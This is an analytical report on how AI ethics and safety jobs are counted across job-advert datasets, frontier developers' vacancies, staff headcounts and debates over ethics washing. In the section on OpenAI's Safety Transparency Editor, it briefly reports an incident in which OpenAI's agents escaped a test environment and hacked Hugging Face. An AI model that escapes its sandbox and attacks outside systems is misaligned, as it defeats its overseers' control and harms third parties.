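| CSET | US AI adverts, 2018–2023 | Any of 30 ethics skills or 58 governance skills, such as fairness or privacy law | About 6%, rising to 10% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | AI adverts in 22 countries, year to March 2025 | Phrases such as "responsible AI" or "AI safety" | 0.9% |
| Bittle | US AI adverts, early 2023 | "AI" together with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy" | 0.47% |

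CSET's figure for 2023 is about ten times Indeed's and more than twenty times Bittle's. The CSET and Indeed figures cover different years, countries and job sites. But Bittle and CSET both used Lightcast's data for the same country and year, so the gap between their figures must come almost entirely from how they defined the jobs.

Suppose a bank advertises for an engineer to detect card fraud with machine learning, and asks for some knowledge of privacy law. CSET's method would count this advert, but a search for "responsible AI" would miss it. If a software company advertises for a salesperson and ends the advert with a sentence about its commitment to responsible AI, Indeed's method would count it even though the job involves no ethics work. A hospital might want someone to check that a diagnostic model works equally well for all its patients. If the advert mentions fairness but uses none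 of the fixed phrases, only CSET's method might find it.

The broad count is therefore a better measure of how many AI jobs call for some knowledge of ethics, law or risk, and the narrow counts are better measures of how far the vocabulary of responsible AI has spread. None of these counts shows how many people companies want for full-time ethics and safety work. CSET acknowledges that it did not separate these specialists from people who spend a small part of their job on ethics or governance, and that most of the people it counts would not have a title like "AI Governance Lead".

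Sources also define an AI job differently. CSET counted 4.46 million adverts over six years, an average of 743,000 a year, and even in the weak year of 2023 its count must have been far higher than Bittle's half-year figure would suggest. CSET's 72 keywords evidently took in many jobs that Bittle's definition left out. Definitions can change over time too. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, and the list now covers ethics and governance. CSET used the same definition for all six years, which makes its trend more trustworthy than its totals.

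Even the ranking of occupations depends on what the researchers divide by. CSET divided by all the adverts in each occupation, and computer scientists lead its list. Indeed Hiring Lab divided by only the AI adverts in each occupation. In its US data, legal jobs have one of the highest shares, at 3.5%, with banking and research at 2.3%, while technology jobs tend to be lower.

The two rankings can both be right. Hiring Lab reported that nearly 45% of US adverts for data and analytics jobs contained AI terms in December 2025. If 1% of those also mentioned responsible AI, that would be about 4.5 in every 1,000 data adverts. If only 5% of legal adverts mentioned AI, and 3.5% of those mentioned responsible AI, that would be fewer than two in every 1,000 legal adverts. An applicant who wants to work on responsible AI could therefore find more vacancies in data science, even though lawyers who work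 with AI may hear more about it.

### Regulation or reputation

Gallacher and Aoki compared each country's share of adverts that mention responsible AI with its score for AI legislation in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. They found no clear relationship, so they suggested that companies' reputations and international strategies might explain the wording as much as regulation does, or more. Gentle's version for recruiters, *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise*, gives the correlation as 0.21.

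A correlation of 0.21 is weak, but with so few countries it is also very uncertain. If Gallacher and Aoki used all 22, we can work out a 95% confidence interval with Fisher's method, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.21/0.79) ≈ 0.213

The standard error is 1/√(22 − 3), or about 0.229, so the interval runs from 0.213 − 1.96 × 0.229 to 0.213 + 1.96 × 0.229. Converted back to correlations, that is −0.23 to 0.58. The data are compatible with no relationship, a slightly negative one, or a fairly strong positive one. If the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of 22 countries would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. With fewer countries, the interval would be wider.

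Gallacher and Aoki tried several other measures of regulation from the same Stanford tool and got similar results. This makes it less likely that their result came from an unlucky choice of index, but it adds no countries, and all the measures may share the same faults. Gentle reports that the UK has the highest legislation score, although it had no general AI law in 2025. A high score may therefore reflect how much lawmakers discuss AI more than what they require of companies. The EU's AI Act had been in force for less than a year by March 2025, and most of its duties did not yet apply.

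Regulation could also affect adverts in ways that comparing countries would miss. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so an American firm may want staff who understand it. Gallacher and Aoki point out that multinationals often publish the same advert in several countries. If a company rewrites its standard advert because of a European law and then uses it in Singapore, the law has changed the wording in both places, which weakens the correlation between local law and local wording.

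Something like this has since happened in Canada, where Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in their adverts if they use AI to recruit or screen candidates since the start of 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario adverts with AI terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. In the rest of Canada it rose from 4% to 12%, according to HR Reporter's *Ontario*, partly because employers also used the new wording in provinces where no law required it. A researcher who used the other provinces as a control group would therefore underestimate the law's effect, attributing to it only 11 points of Ontario's 19-point rise.

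Ontario's rule is about job adverts, so it should affect their wording faster and more strongly than the AI Act, which is about AI systems. Still, the Canadian figures show that regulation can change the wording of adverts within months and that the change can cross borders. This weakens the case for using a comparison between countries to rule out an effect of regulation.

Indeed's analysis also has no measure of reputation. Gallacher and Aoki didn't test whether consumer brands or firms with recent scandals used the phrases more often. They offer reputation as an explanation for what regulation seemed not to explain, but differences in industry could also explain it. Luxembourg, for example, has a large financial sector, and banking is one of the fields where responsible AI comes up most. To compare the effects of regulation and reputation properly, researchers could follow the same companies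 before and after a new law and before and after bad publicity. Reputation remains a plausible motive, but the ethics owners' accounts of outside pressure support it better than the correlation does.

### LinkedIn's figure for AI safety

LinkedIn announced on 1 October 2026 that "AI safety roles" had increased by 91% in a year. It made the claim in a press release for Hiring Assistant 2, a product that helps recruiters find candidates. The release doesn't define an AI safety role or give the starting number, so the increase could have been from 100 to 191 or from 100,000 to 191,000.

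By "roles", LinkedIn probably means vacancies, since the same sentence begins with demand for another kind of specialist, but it could also mean jobs that members list on their profiles. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report published the same day, calls the roles vacancies, and its headline says companies are sharply increasing their hiring. The report describes the field broadly, from technical researchers to policy specialists, and one of its examples is a job in child and family safety policy, which many companies would class as trust and safety.

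LinkedIn also said in August 2026 that US adverts for AI jobs had roughly doubled since 2023, which is about 26% a year if growth was steady. Adverts that ask for AI literacy, a broader category, rose by about 65% a year, according to LinkedIn figures in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired* (Rijo, 2026). If all these figures are comparable, demand for AI safety staff grew faster than demand for AI skills in general. But a small category can easily grow quickly, and companies that rename existing jobs also push the number up.

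Newer data from Lightcast and Indeed cover AI jobs as a whole. After falling in 2023, US demand for AI skills grew by 20% in 2024, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025*. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) reports that the share of US adverts on Indeed with AI terms rose from 4.2% in December 2025 to 5.4% by the end of April 2026. The number of adverts for ethics and safety staff could therefore have grown considerably even if their share of AI adverts stayed the same.

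These percentages allow a very rough estimate of the number of jobs. The United States had 7.08 million job openings in August 2026, according to *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026). If 5.4% of those involved AI, and 1% of the AI openings mentioned responsible AI, about 3,800 openings would mention it. With CSET's 10%, there would be about 38,000. The calculation mixes sources that count different things, and adverts don't correspond exactly to openings, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of responsible AI.

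### From an advert to a person in a post

None of the counts shows how many people were hired through the adverts. A company may advertise a post and then freeze its budget, appoint someone from inside, or leave the advert up to collect CVs. One advert may also recruit several people. Burleigh reports that the number of Americans hired each month in 2026 was approaching its lowest level in ten years, excluding the pandemic, while millions of openings remained.

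Lightcast's figures also leave out jobs that employers don't advertise online, as Our World in Data points out. Bittle takes the low share of ethical AI adverts as a sign that concern about it hasn't reached every level of companies. Gallacher and Aoki suggest that if the ideal share is above 1%, firms are investing too little in reducing risk. Both inferences assume that companies deal with a new problem by hiring. For example, a bank that trains 200 of its existing risk managers to assess AI would add nothing to either count.

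Copied text, by contrast, inflates the count. Lightcast removes duplicate adverts, but a company can put the same paragraph into adverts for 500 different jobs, and a keyword search will find all 500. Gallacher and Aoki partly checked for this by searching job titles as well as descriptions, and report similar patterns. Standard text is harder to fit into a title, so it is less likely that copying alone produced the trend. They don't say how many titles matched, though that number would be a much better guide to the demand for specialists than the 0.9%.

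An advert also signals what kind of employer a company is, as Bittle writes, so a phrase like "responsible AI" may be meant to attract applicants or reassure clients. The consultancies PwC and Deloitte are often among the first to advertise for new skills, because they explain new fields to corporate clients. The people they hire may spend their time advising other companies and have no say over any AI system their own employer builds.

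Indeed Hiring Lab has shown how to separate some of this language from actual duties. Its researchers extracted the words around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand US adverts from July 2024 to June 2025, then used software to group them by theme. In 52% of the adverts, the main theme was building or directly using AI. In another 14%, it was AI tools for recruitment, such as a text-message service that a restaurant uses to handle applications. About a quarter had no clear theme, and some of these simply invited people to join "the next great AI growth story".

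This affects Indeed's figure for responsible AI too, because the total used to calculate the share includes adverts with no real AI work. If we leave out the recruitment tools and the adverts without a clear theme, and assume that none of them mentioned responsible AI, the US share rises from 1% to about 1.6%. But if some of the responsible AI phrases don't describe real duties either, the share of adverts that do would be lower. Applying the same analysis to the words around "responsible AI" would show how many of those adverts describe a task.

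Some requirements of the job are unlikely to appear in any advert. An AI ethicist may have to recommend something that costs the employer money, and CSET cites another researcher's view that the work takes bravery. Even an employer who wanted bravery would probably not list it as a required skill, so adverts are unlikely to show which employers want it.

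## What the leading AI developers are hiring for

Counts of job adverts across the whole labour market mix banks and consultancies with the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. These companies, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish vacancies on their careers pages, so anyone can count how many of a firm's public openings are for safety work.

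Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted job openings by type for the research group Epoch AI, using data from early March 2026. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a year, their share of openings had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Six percentage points of the rise at each company came from jobs helping customers use AI, such as "forward deployed engineers", who work on a client's own systems. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

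Those two research shares probably represent similar numbers of jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, according to Denain and Hutcheson, so it must have had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Anthropic's careers page listed 408 openings that month, and 12% of 408 is also about 50.

Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety because they were studying the firms' products, customers and supplies of computing power and data. Safety jobs fall into more than one of their categories. A scientist who studies whether models deceive their users would presumably count as research, while an analyst who bans scammers would not. Safety's share of Anthropic's hiring could therefore be higher or lower than the 12%.

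The growth in sales hiring doesn't show that safety hiring fell, either. If Anthropic had added only sales jobs and kept the same number of other openings, a group outside sales with 9% of the openings at the start of the year would have had 7.5% at the end.

### A count that includes safety

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter post, includes safety as a category in its breakdown of vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its author sorted the vacancies with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and questioned most of the results. The post is undated, but it mentions a holiday and treats 2025 as past, so the data probably come from around New Year 2026.

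Anthropic had the most safety openings, many of them for engineers on its Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse of its models. The author found ordinary security jobs at OpenAI but no public vacancies on its alignment team. Google DeepMind's safety hiring was unremarkable. The author gives no percentages for safety jobs.

The "Safety/Security" category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering. Alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) come under research, so the category includes engineers who protect the company's laptops but not scientists who try to make models honest. The ranking of the three firms could change if the category included alignment and interpretability and left out security engineering.

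The total also looks low. Two or three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had about 1,100 openings between them. Hiring may have grown very fast, or the software may have missed some listings.

OpenAI advertised safety research jobs later in 2026. Its careers site listed *Technical Lead, Safety Research* in June and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* in August, both in a department called Safety Systems. These two listings show that the absence of alignment vacancies around New Year was not a permanent policy, but they are too few to show how much safety research OpenAI was hiring for.

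### One firm's safety share, counted four ways

We can see how much the definition matters by sorting all of one company's openings by job title. Anthropic's careers page, *Join our team*, listed 424 openings in early April 2026.

Six openings fit the narrowest reasonable definition of safety research, which covers only alignment, interpretability and honesty. A broader definition brings the total to 13 by adding three openings on the Frontier Red Team (which studies dangerous abilities such as hacking), two on the effects of AI on society, and two fellowships in AI safety and AI security.

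Another 25 jobs are in the Safeguards department or have "Safeguards" in the title. Whether they count as AI safety jobs is debatable. Anthropic's advert for a *Software Engineer, Safeguards* gives the department's name as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", but the engineer's duties include detecting unwanted behaviour by models as well as preventing misuse.

The widest definition adds 25 openings in security and IT. There is a strong case for counting some of these as safety work, because someone who stole a copy of a model could remove its protections. The case is weak for others, such as the IT support engineer and the manager of security at the New York office.

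The March version of Anthropic's *Join our team* allows the same count a month earlier.

| What counts as safety | Early March (408 openings) | Early April (424 openings) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and honesty research | 7 (1.7%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| All safety research | 15 (3.7%) | 13 (3.1%) |
| Safety research and Safeguards | 37 (9.1%) | 38 (9.0%) |
| Safety research, Safeguards, security and IT | 65 (15.9%) | 63 (14.9%) |

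The safety share depended far more on the definition used than on the month. In April it ranged from 1.4% to 14.9% across definitions, while no row changed by much more than one percentage point between March and April. Counting Safeguards roles with safety research, for example, would nearly triple Anthropic's count.

The definition of safety work also affects how technical it appears. The 13 research jobs are all technical, so counting only those makes safety work at Anthropic look entirely technical. About half of the 25 Safeguards jobs are technical too, but the rest are mainly for people who write usage policies, enforce them or investigate dangerous users, which is closer to compliance. Roughly two-thirds of all 38 jobs are technical.

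Some jobs are hard to classify from the title alone, such as a research engineer who trains models in cybersecurity, which could help defenders or attackers. Two of the 13 research listings are "expressions of interest", which invite applications without necessarily offering a current vacancy. The number of listings depends on how the firm divides jobs among them. In April, Anthropic had eight listings for much the same sales job in London and Dublin, with separate versions for French, Portuguese and Spanish speakers. Its safety fellowship had one listing, which covered four locations and may recruit many fellows.

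Anthropic's sales department had 142 openings in April, more than twice as many as safety, Safeguards, security and IT combined. The block of the list that contains the research jobs had 59 openings, of which 13 (22%) were for safety research.

### A job board run by people worried about AI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has ranked catastrophic risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its staff choose jobs for a public board, including some at frontier developers. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the board added an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%, and that it added a record number in January 2025.

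80,000 Hours reports that over roughly the same period, safety-relevant postings became less common at OpenAI and more common at Google DeepMind, but it gives no numbers for either company. It also warns that its staff had become better at finding postings, which would make the field seem to grow faster than it did.

A board like this lists only the advertised jobs that its advisers think are worth doing. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page listed 30 safety, policy and security jobs in March 2026, about 4% of the company's openings. On the same page, the advisers write that they "do not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI because of its record on safety. The earlier fall in OpenAI listings could mean that the company advertised fewer safety jobs, that the advisers trusted it less, or both.

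The advisers at 80,000 Hours have doubts about Anthropic too. On their *Anthropic* page, they accuse frontier companies of "gambling with our future" and tell readers to take a safety job at one only if they have a confident case that it will reduce risk and have tested that case on others. The page showed 38 jobs at one point in 2026, but these include policy and security jobs, so they are not the same 38 as in the table.

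Other critics think the board lists too many jobs at these companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some of the listed jobs look like lobbying or engineering support. Even people who fear catastrophe disagree about which jobs reduce the risk.

The advisers' priorities can also affect the data. Listings that called for policy skills increased after mid-2023. 80,000 Hours notes that this coincided with its decision to rank AI governance and policy as its top career path. Governments and companies were probably hiring more policy staff at the time, but the advisers also had a new reason to look for such jobs.

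The board's records are still useful for comparing the skills that different employers want. The board carried 3,654 adverts in AI safety and security from March 2023 to March 2026. Research was the most common skill, at 43% of adverts, followed by policy at 24%, software engineering at 21% and information security at 19%. These figures add up to more than 100% because many adverts had more than one skill tag.

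Only 645 of these adverts came from six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Their order was quite different.

| Skill | All 3,654 adverts | 645 adverts from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 19% | 49% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% |
| Research | 43% | 37% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% |

Information security was the most common skill in the developers' adverts, at least among the jobs that the advisers chose to list, although the overall totals could suggest that AI safety is mostly research. Of the 645 developer adverts, 314 (49%) had the information security tag. Another 187 (29%) called for research but not information security.

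The board is a poor source on communications work at these companies. Outreach skills appeared in 21% of the nonprofit adverts in the data, but the board has no reason to list an ordinary press officer's job at Anthropic. The company's own page listed five communications openings in March 2026. The board also leaves out most of the fairness and privacy work that banks and hospitals advertise, because its advisers focus on the largest risks from AI.

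### Experience required

Few of the advertised safety jobs are clearly open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 openings from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title, such as director or department head. Anthropic, which the snapshot treated separately because most of its jobs aren't in safety, had almost the same share of early-career jobs.

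The snapshot counts a job as accessible if its title contains a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the description sets a minimum of two years' experience or less. Nearly half the jobs were neither accessible by this test nor explicitly senior. Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a minimum number of years, and the median was four. Some of the other 58 may have been open to a talented beginner, so 6% is best read as a lower limit on the share of advertised jobs a beginner could get.

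80,000 Hours found that jobs for junior and mid-career people dominated its board. This seems to conflict with the snapshot, but 80,000 Hours defines "junior" as one to four years of experience, so a job that requires three years would count as junior on its board and as out of reach in the snapshot. Both sources report that complete beginners have few options and that employers fill many senior posts without advertising them. The true mix of jobs is therefore probably even more senior than the adverts suggest.

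Requiring experience could affect how the job turns out, because a newcomer may find it harder to challenge a product team than someone who has launched products before. The snapshot can't show whether this is true.

### How many safety staff the companies have

Vacancies show where a company wants to add or replace people, but they can give a poor idea of who already works there. For example, a developer might have 4,000 employees, 160 of them (4%) in safety. If it advertises and fills 400 new jobs, 36 of them (9%) in safety, it will have 196 safety staff among 4,400 employees, which is still only 4.5%.

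The best-known estimate of existing safety staff comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published on 18 March, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called her figures "a rough estimate" and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

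Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety. Mentat also says that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety role" is undefined. Alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs, and the count could include or exclude any of them.

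The average doesn't show how much the firms differ. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson used similar numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 combined.

Her definition seems to have covered more than research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field has 620 full-time-equivalent technical AI safety researchers, with 30 at Google DeepMind and only 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI may have hired more by March 2026, but growth from 15 to 200 that quickly seems unlikely. The larger figure probably includes people who build safeguards, test models before launch or enforce usage rules.

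Olson's figure could depend heavily on whether she counted safeguards staff. Among Anthropic's vacancies, adding Safeguards to safety research tripled the number of jobs. If the four companies' staff were split in the same way and Olson counted only researchers, a count that included safeguards staff would come to about 10%. If her 373 already included them, researchers alone would be a little over 1%. These figures illustrate the uncertainty and are not estimates, because the mix of staff may differ from the mix of vacancies. A count of full-time safety staff would also leave out an engineer who spends one day a week on safety.

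Her comparison with a rounding error therefore depends partly on a definition that nobody can check. The comparison is also about money, which a headcount doesn't fully capture because it leaves out the computing power each group uses, and that may be very unequal. Her broader claim, that safety staff are a small minority, is better supported. Even when safety work is defined broadly enough to include IT support, about 85% of Anthropic's vacancies were for something else.

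Total staff numbers are changing quickly too. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, cites a *Financial Times* report from March that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. If about 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, their share was 4.4%. OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep that share at 8,000 employees. If it hired no more safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5%.

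## Ethics and safety as communications work

Much of what the public knows about an AI system's safety comes from people its developer pays to explain it. Their communication outside the company includes published principles, safety reports and policy advocacy. They also train and persuade colleagues, and help departments understand each other, for example by explaining a legal duty to engineers or a test result to lawyers.

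O'Brien, one of Microsoft's first AI ethicists, worked mostly with audiences outside the company. He started in May 2018 and was soon travelling the world, largely to speak at conferences, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* He saw part of his job as spreading the ideas of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who was too busy to campaign for all of them himself.

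The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed did more internal communication. These staff generally found engineers and product managers "agreeable", and one interviewee said everyone was happy to help. But they often couldn't get their recommendations into products. They had little authority and little backing from senior leaders, so they relied on persuasion and diplomacy. Outside auditors have a similar problem. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

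The charge of ethics washing concerns what a company tells outsiders. An ethics workshop for engineers, even a useless one, can't improve the company's reputation if nobody outside hears about it. The workshop becomes relevant to the charge once the company advertises that all its engineers have taken ethics training.

### What counts as ethics washing

Critics often use the term "ethics washing", but scholars have seldom analysed it. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) found only 20 English-language documents that used it in the academic database Web of Science, as of April 2024. Fifteen of them defined it. All the definitions describe an organisation that signals a commitment to ethics that its conduct or intentions don't match. A company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics may deserve criticism, but not for ethics washing.

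Definitions of ethics washing differ on whether the company must intend to mislead. Kaspersen and Wallach, whom the Carnegie Council quotes in its definition, imply that it must, describing firms that create an "illusory sense" that they are dealing with ethical issues "to justify pressing forward" with their systems. Biddle and colleagues leave intentions out because outsiders can observe only conduct. The drawback is that a well-meaning company with an ineffective fairness programme could be guilty of ethics washing, when many people would call it incompetent.

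Rozeboom, in *Corporate Sincerity*, offers a test somewhere between the two. A company is sincere if its statement expresses certain values and those values guide the statement. If a developer publishes favourable results from a safety test, on Rozeboom's account it would help to know whether the developer also publishes unfavourable ones.

### OpenAI's advert for a Safety Transparency Editor

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI advertised for a Safety Transparency Editor to write about its safety work for the public. Marketing Brew, a trade publication, covered the advert that August as part of a wider trend. It linked the hiring to public fears about AI and to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But a job-board copy of the advert dates from about 16 July, so OpenAI may have planned the role before the incident.

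The editor's main product is the system card, a report that OpenAI publishes with almost every major model. It describes how the company trained the model and tested its safety, how capable the model is in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, what safeguards it has and what risks remain. Most system cards are dozens of pages long, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震* (2026).

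The four questions for classifying a job can be applied to OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* and, for comparison, to its *Research Communications Manager, Safety*, a more conventional communications post.

| | Safety Transparency Editor | Research Communications Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Marketing, in a team that belongs to Safety Systems | Communications |
| Who uses the output | Policymakers, journalists, researchers and other outside experts | Researchers, journalists, policymakers and the wider public |
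| What counts as success | Outsiders understand the safety measures and the uncertainties that remain | Outsiders understand the research, without exaggeration or "unnecessary alarm" |
| Power to delay a release | None stated | None stated |
| Base pay | $220,000–$245,000 | $185,000–$205,000 |

OpenAI lists the editor's job under Marketing, but describes it as part of the Trustworthy AI team within Safety Systems, which handles safety tests, safeguards and decisions about deployment. It lists another job in the same team, *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, under Safety Systems. The Marketing label may be purely administrative, but OpenAI doesn't say who the editor reports to, so an applicant can't tell whether a marketing manager or a safety scientist would have the final say on which caveats stay in a system card.

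The other answers point clearly to communications. The readers are outsiders, and success means they understand OpenAI's safety work. But the two jobs differ in how much bad news they allow for. The editor has to decide which caveats to highlight and explain what the company still doesn't know. The communications manager has to spot reputational risks early and reinforce OpenAI's point of view. In an earlier advert for a safety press officer, OpenAI settled the conclusion in advance by asking for "clear, confident narratives that show our commitment to transparency".

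Neither advert mentions any say over releases. The editor is responsible for the narrative of each system card from the first draft to publication, and could perhaps delay a launch by refusing to finish one. But OpenAI also wants the editor to speed up this work and automate repetitive parts of it, so the editor is likely to face pressure to finish cards quickly.

The job could still affect a product through the editor's conversations with colleagues. To write a system card, the editor must question the people who test the model, attack it, check it for legal problems and launch it. An editor who asks why there is no test for a particular risk may prompt someone to run one. A company that wanted this would bring the editor in while there was still time to change the model.

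The editor's salary is about twice the figure Donig gave for "ethics theater", although both jobs consist of writing for worried outsiders. The salary shows that OpenAI values the work highly, but not whether it values it for informing those readers or for reassuring them.

Other "narrative" jobs that Marketing Brew found are closer to sales or lobbying. Anthropic wanted someone to tell business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI". Cohere, a Canadian developer, wanted a manager to prepare messages on sensitive policy questions, including security and copyright.

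### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company in late September 2026 after three and a half years. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the departure, according to Sina's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). Robinson had overseen the reports for 12 launches and was the main drafter of the current Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous abilities. QbitAI reported that OpenAI had not named a successor by 3 October. The advert for an editor appeared about two months before Robinson left, so the editor would have joined the work he led rather than replaced him.

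Robinson described his job as helping outsiders understand and trust OpenAI's technical safety work. Those aims can conflict, because outsiders who understand that a safeguard is weak should trust it less.

A safety leader who quit OpenAI wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". He argued that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, and he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. He wants AI companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International also reported that OpenAI was pausing training at the time, which is some evidence that the company can slow down.

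The criticism carries weight because Robinson wrote many of the rules himself and so had reason to believe in them. Some readers were less impressed. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), one commenter wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know but wouldn't settle much, because wealth may explain why someone feels free to speak, while a critic who still owns shares has a financial reason to keep quiet. The more serious limitation is that his criticism is one person's judgement of a culture, and OpenAI's reply is too general to check against it.

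Robinson's criticism can be right even if none of the 12 reports is false. A company can accurately describe hurried testing in a system card and still launch the model. The communication is honest, but readers who take a long report as a sign of care will be misled.

Another former employee, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also thought that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. If Kokotajlo was right, even careful readers of the company's publications would have underestimated the risks, because some of the evidence was never published.

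### Legitimacy without change

Critics of these jobs argue that when public criticism threatens a company's reputation and may lead to regulation, the company hires respected people, publishes principles and explains its safety work. In their view, this reassures journalists, customers and lawmakers, so the pressure falls and the company builds what it would have built anyway.

Some evidence supports the first steps. The ethics owners whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed worked in companies that wrote codes of ethics partly to prevent legislation, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. A chapter on ethics washing in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) says that companies decide what their in-house philosophers may work on and fund the outside research that suits them. An employee can suggest a fairer credit-scoring model, but can hardly start a campaign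 to ban AI from credit scoring. A sincere ethicist may therefore help to keep public debate on questions that the company finds acceptable.

The last step, that products stay the same, is much harder to establish. Privacy is a discouraging precedent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites research that found privacy staff's work was often symbolic and failed to protect consumers. In AI, the standard example is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019 to help the company apply its AI principles. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, following criticism of its membership from inside and outside the company.

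Biddle and colleagues use the council as an example of a merely symbolic ethics office. The council's design supports this reading, because nobody at Google was obliged to listen to it. But it hardly had time to advise on anything, so the case can't show that Google would have ignored its advice. The case is better evidence of what Google was willing to announce than of how ethics advice affects products.

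Biddle and colleagues propose questions that would produce stronger evidence: whether projects must get the ethics office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it or demanded substantial changes, and whether other departments consistently follow its requirements. For OpenAI's transparency work, an investigator could compare drafts of system cards with the final versions and check whether anyone changed a model, added a safeguard or delayed a launch because of what the writers found. The charge would be much stronger if 12 sets of drafts raised serious problems and none led to a change, but hard to maintain if several did.

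Reading only the published cards would bias the result. OpenAI publishes a card when it releases a model, so a model it cancelled over safety concerns might never have one. Developers may also fix a problem early because they know someone will have to write about it, in which case the reporting has changed the product even though no draft records a dispute.

The investigator would also need to show that the communication gave the company legitimacy. A lawmaker who cites a company's principles as a reason to drop a bill would be good evidence. Rising public trust would be weaker evidence, because people may trust a product because it works well.

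Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power in the organisation. To have power, it must help the organisation cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be central enough that closing it would quickly disrupt the main work. But a very good communications team might meet all three conditions without making the models any safer. It would deal with unpredictable public reactions and have rare skills, and closing it would disrupt launches if every launch needed a system card.

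They nearly concede this when they describe a "co-opted" ethics office, which has power but helps to cover up misconduct. They also describe companies that skip ethics review when a deadline is near, and ethics offices that are too small for their organisation. These examples show why their questions about refused and altered projects are more useful than the general test of power.

### Holding a company to its word

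Defenders of published commitments reply that even a self-interested promise is useful to outsiders, because they can accuse the company of breaking it.

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team can be checked because it included a number. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Journalists later reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

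The promise helped the critics. Many research teams complain that they lack resources, but because OpenAI had promised a figure publicly, critics could accuse it of breaking its word. They still depended on insiders to learn that something was wrong, since outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its computing power. The departures and criticism led OpenAI to reassure the public about safety, as Axios reported, but the team stayed closed.

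Google's critics had achieved more in nine days in 2019, but the advisory council they brought to an end had no power, so the company lost little. No published commitment forced the company to do something expensive in either case. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment. Where a law requires safety reports, a regulator may be able to do more than criticize the company.

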